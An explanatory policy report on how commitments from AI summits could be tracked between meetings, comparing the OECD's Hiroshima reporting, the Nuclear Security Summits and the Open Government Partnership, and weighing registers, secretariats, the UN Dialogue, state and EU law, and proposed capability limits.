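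### The G7 hands its AI code to the OECD

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The code asks companies to assess risks, report incidents and share information. When Italy took over the presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies were following the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD has permanent staff in Paris, so the monitoring did not depend on which country was presiding.

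The OECD launched a reporting system on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies answer a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

By late November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, with 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Of the 25 organisations that reported in the first year, 16 reported again in the second, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Fujitsu and NTT. This count treats one unnamed American entry in each year as Google's. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and AI21 were among those that did not report again. Amazon had not either, but it published its first report only at the end of October 2025, so it was at most a few weeks late.

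The record is slightly better for companies that had committed in advance. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that had agreed to take part when the system opened. All 13 reported in 2025, and 10 have reported again.

Deadlines mattered here too. The first was 15 April 2025, and 19 of that year's 25 reports appeared by 23 April. In June 2026 the OECD introduced a revised form and encouraged organisations to use it by 1 September if they wanted to be part of its next analysis (OECD, 2026). A month after that date, it published 31 of the year's 35 reports on a single day.

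The country holding the G7 presidency still had an influence. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France presided, including the Paris transport operator RATP. The revised form, which the OECD (2026) designed partly to help smaller firms, probably brought in some of them, but it was available in every country. A presidency seems able to recruit new participants, while the office makes sure earlier ones are invited again.

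Participation is weak evidence of how safe a company's AI is. The OECD does not verify the reports, and it says that publishing one does not certify that a company follows the code. The list of participants is also a poor guide to who builds the most powerful systems. A preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice, while only six of the 20 companies behind the Seoul commitments have reported: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies also give up very little by describing what they already do. The reporting system shows that an existing office can get many companies to report again after a year, at least when it asks for something this easy.

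### The Nuclear Security Summits

The nuclear summits had more demanding goals and no permanent office. In April 2009 President Obama called for governments to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and a year later he invited the leaders of 46 other countries to Washington. They met again in Seoul in 2012, in The Hague in 2014 and in Washington in 2016. As at the AI summits, governments took turns hosting and signed no treaty.

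Each government could bring its own pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift". From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets", on subjects such as the security of radioactive sources in hospitals. Government representatives known as sherpas negotiated the texts, and at each summit governments described what they had done since the last one.

Most house gifts were easy to check. In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, by the next summit. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. Two American research groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, reviewed 67 pledges that 30 countries had made in Washington and found that the countries had kept about 80% of them within two years.

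These pledges were easier to keep than a promise to cut emissions or delay an AI model, for a few reasons. The United States often paid to remove the material and arranged the transport. The uranium was usually in research reactors that could switch to a safer fuel, so few industries lost money. A president also took a personal interest, which made it awkward to arrive with nothing to report.

The summits were less successful with the countries that mattered most. Leaders discussed mainly civilian material, although most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes. Russia, which has the largest stock, stayed away from the last summit in 2016, two years after it annexed Crimea.

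Obama had never meant the series to be permanent, and the participants used the 2016 summit to pass on its work. They adopted action plans for five bodies, including the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already advised governments on nuclear security. About 40 countries formed a contact group of officials. The IAEA has since held large ministerial conferences on nuclear security every three or four years. In May 2016, an older treaty amendment on protecting nuclear material entered into force, which gave the subject a more permanent legal basis. Many leaders had promised at the summits to ratify it.

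The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material is a rough guide to what happened next. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted 32 in 2012, 24 in 2016, and 22 in both 2018 and 2023. It warned in 2020 that improvements in security had slowed markedly since the summits, and found in 2023 that conditions were getting worse in many countries.

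Progress probably stopped partly because leaders no longer had a summit to prepare for. But the countries that had little use for the material gave it up first, and those that still have it include nine with nuclear weapons, so progress would have slowed even if the summits had continued. Relations between Washington and Moscow would also have been just as bad.

### The Open Government Partnership

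The Open Government Partnership comes closest to combining a full pledge cycle with a permanent office. Eight governments founded it in 2011 to make public administration more open, for example by publishing government contracts or the names of people who own companies. About 75 countries now belong, along with many local governments. Its chairs rotate, and governments and civil society organisations have equal numbers of seats on its steering committee.

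Each national government writes an action plan with civil society groups, usually every two years. A permanent support unit keeps the calendar, helps governments prepare their plans and publishes them. A separate group of researchers, the Independent Reporting Mechanism, assesses every plan and how far the government has carried it out. This goes further than the Paris Agreement, under which no one grades a country's target.

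The Open Government Partnership sends a letter to a government that misses its deadlines, and can declare it inactive if it keeps missing them. In 2016 the partnership declared Turkey inactive for not delivering a new plan. That year it also declared Azerbaijan inactive over restrictions on civil society groups. Hungary left in December 2016 while the partnership was looking into similar complaints. Members can therefore avoid an unwelcome review by leaving, but they have to leave publicly.

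The reviewers found that governments largely or fully carry out roughly two-thirds of their commitments, but only about one in five has made a government much more open. Governments choose their own commitments, and a new website is easier to deliver than a law that exposes the finances of a minister's associates. The reviewers can point out that a plan is weak, but the government decides whether to strengthen it. The two-thirds figure also leaves out the commitments that countries would have failed to carry out if they had not quit.

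### What did the more successful pledges have in common?

In the nuclear and open government cases, readers could check whether an individual government had kept its pledge. They can't do this for the methane pledge or the G20 subsidy promise, even though UN agencies and researchers publish plenty of figures on both. An office that took over the methane pledge would first have to persuade 159 governments to name their own targets.

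A near deadline also helped, as long as participants were expected to report. Ukraine had two years to remove its uranium, and most companies in the Hiroshima system reported around a deadline. The forest declaration's 2030 deadline was nine years away when leaders signed it, and many of them expected to be out of office by then. The G20 meets every year but doesn't ask each member what it has done about its subsidies.

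A body outside the summit could keep the records. Private research groups checked the nuclear pledges and the OECD looks after the Hiroshima reports, while the Open Government Partnership has its own staff. The nuclear summits are the best evidence that a series can do without a permanent office for a while. The US government did much of an office's work for six years, and participants arranged for other bodies to take over before it lost interest.

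In every case, governments and companies were best at keeping promises that were cheap or that someone else paid for. But low cost wasn't enough by itself. Hoppe and Scheewel point out that many methane cuts in the oil and gas industry would even be profitable, yet companies still haven't made them.

### Did the offices make the difference?

These cases can't show that offices make pledges last. Governments are more likely to pay for staff when they care about a pledge, and they are also more likely to keep a pledge they care about, so pledges with an office could last longer even if the office had no effect.

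In an invented example, governments make 100 pledges and care about half of them. They keep 80% of the pledges they care about and 20% of the others, with or without an office. They set up offices for 40 of the 50 they care about and for 10 of the rest. They then keep 34 of the 50 pledges with an office (68%) and 16 of the 50 without one (32%). The offices appear to double the success rate even though they have no effect, because governments set up most of them for pledges they care about.

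Governments may also create an office for a promise because it is hard to keep, as with emissions, in which case the office looks less useful than it is. A pledge that survives for other reasons may get an office later, just as some of the informal groups that Vabulas and Snidal studied eventually gained a secretariat.

The choice of cases adds a further bias because people still write about the nuclear summits and the G20 subsidy promise, while many other summit promises disappeared so completely that no one has counted how many governments kept them. Most of those promises probably had no permanent office.

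The nuclear summits ended because Obama had planned a limited series, not because governments were breaking their pledges, so they allow a useful comparison of the same pledgers before and after a change. The slowdown that followed is consistent with the view that regular meetings matter, but the easier material had already gone and relations with Russia had collapsed. The Hiroshima code, by contrast, gained institutional support when the G7 passed it to the OECD. No comparable public reports existed before then, and 44 organisations published them afterwards. It is hard to see how that would have happened without someone to design the questions and publish the answers. But this is evidence only about reporting. Companies might follow the code to the same extent if nobody collected the reports.

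## What could carry AI pledges from one summit to the next?

No government that has hosted an AI summit has put anyone in charge of the companies' earlier promises. Proposals range from a public list to a permanent secretariat, and some legislatures have bypassed the summits by writing similar promises into law. A light arrangement could be enough to remind a company that its safety framework is late. Keeping the promises on the programme when a host wants to drop them would take a stronger arrangement, which more governments would have to accept.

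### A public list of promises

The least demanding proposal needs no government's agreement. In *Building Momentum*, a blog post written just after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised to track what participants agreed at every summit, past and future, and how much of it they have carried out. The partnership is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. It also planned regular calls, starting in spring 2026, to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

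The Partnership on AI's weak point is its lack of independence from the companies it would be tracking. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found it in 2016, and all five signed the Seoul commitments. A complete list would have to show that IBM still has no published framework for severe risks. METR already keeps a list of frameworks, but it has not prompted the missing companies to publish theirs.

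A list would carry more weight if the summit itself kept it. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May 2026 that Swiss officials joined, with more than 65 participants from five regions. Participants wanted a public register that names who is responsible for each commitment and by when, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring, but no new bureaucracy. One of their models was the traffic-light ratings used to follow up UN reviews of countries' human rights records. The Asian group suggested that organisers require an owner and a review process for every commitment before it is announced. The Seoul commitments had a deadline for publishing frameworks but no reviewer, and this rule would have exposed that gap before the announcement, when the hosts could still fill it.

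A separate Swiss consultation, with 42 roundtable participants and 55 written submissions, reached a similar conclusion. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) recommends having a way to follow up and track results in place before the summit. This timing is sensible because a host has the most influence while other governments and companies still want something from its summit. Some contributors also wanted a standing platform in Geneva.

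Swiss officials told the May workshop that they wanted continuity and were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating other forums. The Swiss Federal Council said in August that it wanted partnerships and initiatives with a lasting effect, but it did not announce a register or a reviewer. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications is planning preparatory meetings called Road to Geneva, which would give the organisers several chances to ask companies about earlier pledges.

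### A fixed purpose for the series

A list can't help much if each summit covers a different subject. Before the Paris summit, Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the series should concentrate on advanced AI, give companies and civil society a real role, and stay close to the work of the government institutes that test models. A written plan covering several years would set out the objectives, and hosts would make only small updates to it in most years. Working groups would carry over from one summit to the next.

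Part of the argument for limiting AI summits to a few stable subjects is that leaders have limited attention. Heads of government and chief executives are already invited to the G7, the G20, Davos and several UN meetings, and they will skip an AI summit that offers nothing different. They also can't engage seriously with five subjects in two days. A stable subject helps poorer hosts too, because they can build on their predecessors' work instead of designing a new programme. Fewer subjects also mean fewer declarations and commitments to track.

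France and India did not want a narrow summit, and nobody could make them hold one. But a series that changes with every host also has drawbacks. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticises the summits for incoherent organisation and for giving civil society and academics little say over the agenda. Groups with small budgets find it hard to prepare for a meeting whose subject and rules change every time.

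### The Oxford plan: a troika, a small team and two tracks

Velasco and colleagues set out the widest range of options in a January 2025 policy memo. The group included the adviser who had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, two Google DeepMind employees and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though its members did not necessarily all agree with every recommendation.

Velasco and colleagues compared three levels of support for the summit host. The host could do most of the work itself and consult the previous and next hosts, as in the G20's troika. A small core team could stay on from summit to summit, working with staff whom each host appoints. Or governments could create a permanent, independent secretariat. Velasco and colleagues recommended combining the small team with a troika, and thought the team could grow later if the series needed more support.

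The three hosts would agree on a shared agenda, an idea borrowed from the European Union, where three successive presidencies write a joint plan for their combined 18 months. Each host would keep its own priorities within the plan. This would require close cooperation, and the largest of the three countries might dominate.

A troika would also retain little knowledge of earlier summits, because each host would leave after helping to plan the next one. South Korea would have helped to plan Paris but not New Delhi. The troika for Geneva would consist of India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, none of which was a host when companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The core team is meant to solve this problem, since its staff would still have the files.

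Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks to keep advanced AI on the agenda without taking the summit away from the host. A core group of governments would set the agenda on governing advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. The host would run a broader track on the public benefits of AI and invite whomever it liked. The core group would also meet once a year between summits to discuss technical progress and check earlier commitments.

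Membership of the core group would be the hardest part to negotiate. The memo suggests 15 countries and the European Union, including both the United States and China, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Only members could bid to host, so Switzerland, which is not on the list, could not have offered Geneva for 2027 unless the group had first admitted it.

### How much of the Oxford plan have governments adopted?

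*One Year Later*, an update that Velasco and colleagues published in July 2026, found that the summit series had grown in size and participation and had hosts named through 2028, but still relied on informal arrangements, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

A comparison of the original recommendations with what hosts have announced gives a mixed picture.

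| Recommendation of January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Partly adopted. Switzerland had 16 months' notice and the United Arab Emirates about two years |
| Let core members bid and vote | Not adopted. Governments volunteer |
| Have three successive hosts plan together | Partly adopted. Switzerland prepared its bid with India, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva |
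| Keep a small core team from summit to summit | Not adopted |
| Give advanced AI its own track | Not adopted |
| Hold yearly summits with a technical meeting in between | Partly adopted. Summits are roughly yearly, but the series has no meeting of its own in between |

The hosts have adopted the parts that barely restrict them. Any organiser benefits from knowing the date early and talking to the previous or next host. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the work with India as close collaboration, and that work began before New Delhi had confirmed Geneva as the next venue. But governments can cooperate on logistics without discussing what companies promised at another host's summit.

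In the memo, Velasco and colleagues attribute the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of finding enough political will to create and support any lasting institution, whatever its design.

### Where would a permanent secretariat sit?

Governments usually sign a treaty or agreement first, and the organisation it creates then convenes the meetings. With the AI summits, governments would have to work in reverse and build an organisation around existing meetings. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, mentions permanent staff and a coordination arm as possibilities. It also suggests a shared online record of discussions, decisions and planned actions in the meantime, because the series has no central institution to keep one.

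The quickest way to get permanent staff would be to use an existing organisation. The OECD already collects companies' reports under the G7's Hiroshima code, so it has a questionnaire, a website and staff who know how to follow up on missing replies. However, China is not a member of the OECD, and Velasco and colleagues warn that the choice of organisation could damage trust. The three Chinese companies that have not yet delivered the framework they promised might find a reminder from the OECD easier to ignore than one from a body their own government had helped to set up.

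An OECD office also can't guarantee political attention. In May 2026 the OECD's reporting system received an update on the margins of a G7 ministers' meeting, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A month later the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations in Évian, France, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process.

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. Speakers at a Brookings discussion that month noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described it as more about optics than clear commitments. If it took on the AI summits' pledges, it would lack Western members, much as the OECD lacks China.

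### Could the UN take over?

The United Nations includes China, the United States and every country that the smaller groups leave out. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, as could companies, researchers and civil society. A second session will be held in New York in May 2027, a few weeks before the AI summit in Geneva.

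The Dialogue works alongside a scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's first report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI, according to IISD. The report made no policy recommendations because the co-chairs thought including them would politicise its evidence. The Dialogue is supposed to turn that evidence into direction for policymakers, according to the Tech Policy Press opinion piece *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, which also recommends connecting the UN's work with the network of government testing institutes.

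Neither body, as it stands, could serve as an office for company pledges. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly gave the panel a three-year mandate but has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. Unless governments extend it, the Dialogue will end before the companies at the Geneva summit make their next pledges. António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the July session, but his term as Secretary-General ends this month, so his successor will decide whether to pursue it.

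Governments and other groups also wanted different things from the UN. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the first session, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN secretariat answering to 193 governments might therefore give the safety frameworks of 20 companies a low priority, and the governments would have good reasons for that choice.

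A more modest link could still be useful. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements and suggested using the months between sessions to deepen discussion and find areas of agreement. Participants in the Global Network Initiative workshop wanted to connect summit commitments to the Dialogue to make them part of a longer process. If Switzerland published a progress report in April 2027, governments could question it in New York in May and companies could answer in Geneva in June. This sequence could not be repeated unless the UN renews the Dialogue.

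### Can law do the job instead?

For some companies, publishing a safety framework is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that the two states have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents so that companies do not report the same event in incompatible ways.

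The European Union has combined a law with a voluntary code. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to fine them from August 2026. A developer can sign the code of practice to show how it will comply, but it has to obey the act whether or not it signs. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models write a framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

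These laws supply much of what the Seoul commitments lacked. A named official can write to a company that is late, the duty doesn't end when a new host takes over, and California requires a company to explain changes to its framework. The summits may have helped indirectly, since Velasco and colleagues list the code among the efforts that built on summit commitments. Mistral AI has no public framework on METR's list, but because it signed the code, it must give one to the AI Office if it makes a sufficiently capable model.

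The laws have gaps, though. The framework a company sends to the AI Office does not have to be made public in full. California can punish a company for breaking its framework, but the company writes the framework itself, so it can still remove a promise to pause if it publishes its reasons. A company that does no business in California or the EU can ignore both laws.

Politicians can also change or challenge a law. In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by 16 months, but did not remove the duties on general-purpose models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. Under an order he signed six months later, developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory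 licensing.

If the state laws survive, a summit office could spend less time on American companies' frameworks and more on those of companies elsewhere. It could also compare the thresholds companies have chosen, since none of these laws requires them to be the same.

### One late framework under three designs

Suppose a company signs the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a framework by the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, but has written nothing by January. What happens next depends on who is responsible for the promise.

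| | Host alone | Troika with a small team | Full secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the list? | The government that announced the promise | The team | The secretariat |
| Who writes to the company before the deadline? | France, if it wants to | The team | The secretariat |
| Who writes to it a year later? | India, if it wants to | The team, if the hosts still fund it | The secretariat |
| What if the host drops the subject? | It leaves the programme | The other two hosts can object, and the team still publishes its list | It stays on the agenda unless members agree to delete it |
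| Could this have been ready for Paris? | Yes | Probably | Almost certainly not |

If the host alone is in charge, France inherits a promise it did not obtain and may regard the deadline as a British and Korean matter. According to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute. A company that has missed the deadline therefore gets through the summit without having to answer questions in public, and after February there is no other date when anyone expects to hear from it.

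A small team would write to the company in the autumn and again in January. On 11 February it would publish a list of which companies had delivered and which had not, with any explanations they had sent. France would still control the programme, but South Korea's minister, as a member of the troika, could ask for an hour to discuss a promise made in Seoul. Journalists would still have the list if France refused.

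This design is most vulnerable a year or two later, when South Korea has left the troika and the three governments that remain may prefer to spend the money on something else. They could close the team simply by not renewing its contracts. That would be harder if several governments paid in advance for a fixed term of, say, five years.

A full secretariat could have a rule like the climate process's Rule 16, which automatically puts unfinished business on the next session's agenda. The host would then need other governments' consent to drop the frameworks. But those governments might also use the rules to protect their own companies. If members had to approve each report by consensus, the home country of a company that was late with its framework could insist that the secretariat publish only the total number missing. The founding text would therefore need to give the secretariat the power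 to name companies.

Time would have been the more immediate problem. Governments had less than nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits. That is enough time to lend a few officials to a shared team, but hardly enough to negotiate the budget, location and membership of a new organisation.

In all three cases the company can read the letters and do nothing.

### What would it cost?

The climate secretariat's core budget for 2026–2027 is €81.5 million, or about €41 million a year. The main event of the Geneva AI summit should cost about six million Swiss francs, or a little over €6 million. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls this a rather small budget, though the minister in charge is confident that the summit will succeed.

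A team for the AI pledges would be much smaller than the climate secretariat in Bonn. The secretariat's previous core budget was about €37 million a year and paid for 181 staff, or roughly €200,000 per person including running costs. At that rate, five people would cost about €1 million a year, around a sixth of the cost of the Geneva event.

These figures can't simply be scaled down to estimate the cost of an AI team. The climate secretariat serves 198 parties, while an AI team would start with 20 companies and a handful of documents. But experts who can judge whether a safety framework makes sense can earn far more at an AI company than in Bonn, and a team that tested models itself would need expensive computing power. The core budget also covers only about a third of the climate secretariat's spending, and the Swiss estimate is for a single event.

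Employing a few officials to keep a list of pledges and a calendar for following them up would cost very little compared with what governments already spend on summits. It would be harder to decide which government or organisation should employ them and who could dismiss them.

### Would governments agree to it?

The American government has most openly opposed anything resembling global governance of AI. The White House adviser it sent to the UN Dialogue in July 2026 spoke about adoption and economic growth. Since 11 of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments are American, Washington could make an office largely useless by advising them not to cooperate with it.

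Supporters of a light arrangement can answer that a list of promises does not regulate anyone. The United States endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Declaration and belongs to the network of testing institutes, and five American companies from the Seoul group already report to the OECD. This makes a small team more plausible than a treaty organisation. It would not satisfy an official who suspects that the register will turn into a regulator, and that suspicion has some basis, since California made voluntary safety frameworks a legal requirement for large developers.

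Hosts have their own reason to resist. A president or prime minister spends money and political effort on a summit to set its direction, and may see no point in chairing somebody else's review. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that standard rules could weaken the high-level involvement that made the early summits successful, and their two-track plan is meant to leave the host enough room. A smaller concession might be enough. The core team would prepare one session on earlier promises, and the host would decide everything else.

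An office could still be slow, or come to serve whoever controls it. A secretariat can depend on the country where it sits, on its largest donor, or on the companies that supply its information. Publishing the original promises and the companies' replies in full would limit the harm, because outsiders could check the office's summary against them. Keeping the job narrow would also help, because an official who has to judge whether a company's threshold is safe will need technical evidence and will make enemies.

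### How often should companies renew their promises?

A new climate pledge every five years makes sense because governments need time to pass laws and build power stations. AI changes much faster. The UN's scientific panel reported that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months. If that continued, capacity would grow by the following factors between two rounds of pledges.

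| Time between rounds | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 16 months, as between New Delhi and Geneva | 4.9 times | 16 times |
| Five years | About 380 times | About 33,000 times |

A company that wrote its safeguards for the models of 2024 could not sensibly leave them unchanged until 2029, even though the last row is not a forecast and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the software tasks it can do.

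Meeting more often would not solve this by itself. Velasco and colleagues considered a summit every six months but warned that, without enough preparation and staff, the meetings could become repetitive and leave earlier commitments unfinished. Frequent summits are also hard on countries with few diplomats. Velasco and colleagues preferred a yearly summit with a smaller meeting in between.

Reviews need not follow the summit calendar. A company could report once a year, and again whenever it releases a much more capable model or changes its framework. California's law already works partly this way, requiring a yearly review and publication of changes within 30 days. The summit would then discuss existing reports, and a six-month delay in choosing a host would not stop reviews of the pledges.

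Renewing pledges more often gives companies more chances to weaken them, as several did when they revised their safety frameworks. AI companies have no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's rule that each new plan should go further than the last. A strict version of that rule would be hard to write because some old tests become useless as models improve. A workable rule would keep each promise in force until the company publicly withdraws it, and require the company to show the old and new wording side by side.

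### Who would hold OpenAI's proposed limits?

The question became more pressing on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity.

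Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A number like this would give AI pledges something closer to the tonnes countries use to count emissions.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and could make it much more capable while it stayed under the limit.

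Maintaining these limits would take more work than keeping a list of frameworks. Someone would have to choose the test text and keep it secret, since a company could improve its score by training on it. Different models divide text into different units, so their scores would need a common basis. The tester would need access to models before release, and someone would then have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

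The companies could do this among themselves, but each would have an interest in the result, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products could violate competition law. The government institutes are better placed to do the measuring. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American institute has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But China is not in the institute network, and Chinese developers would not have to stop at a limit their American competitors had accepted.

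A summit could announce the limits and the OECD could publish the scores, but neither has the staff or the authority to tell a company that its safeguards are inadequate. If Kaplan is right about perplexity, whoever is responsible for the limits must also be able to replace the measure when companies learn to get around it. Companies would have to accept that power before they knew how their models would score on the next test.
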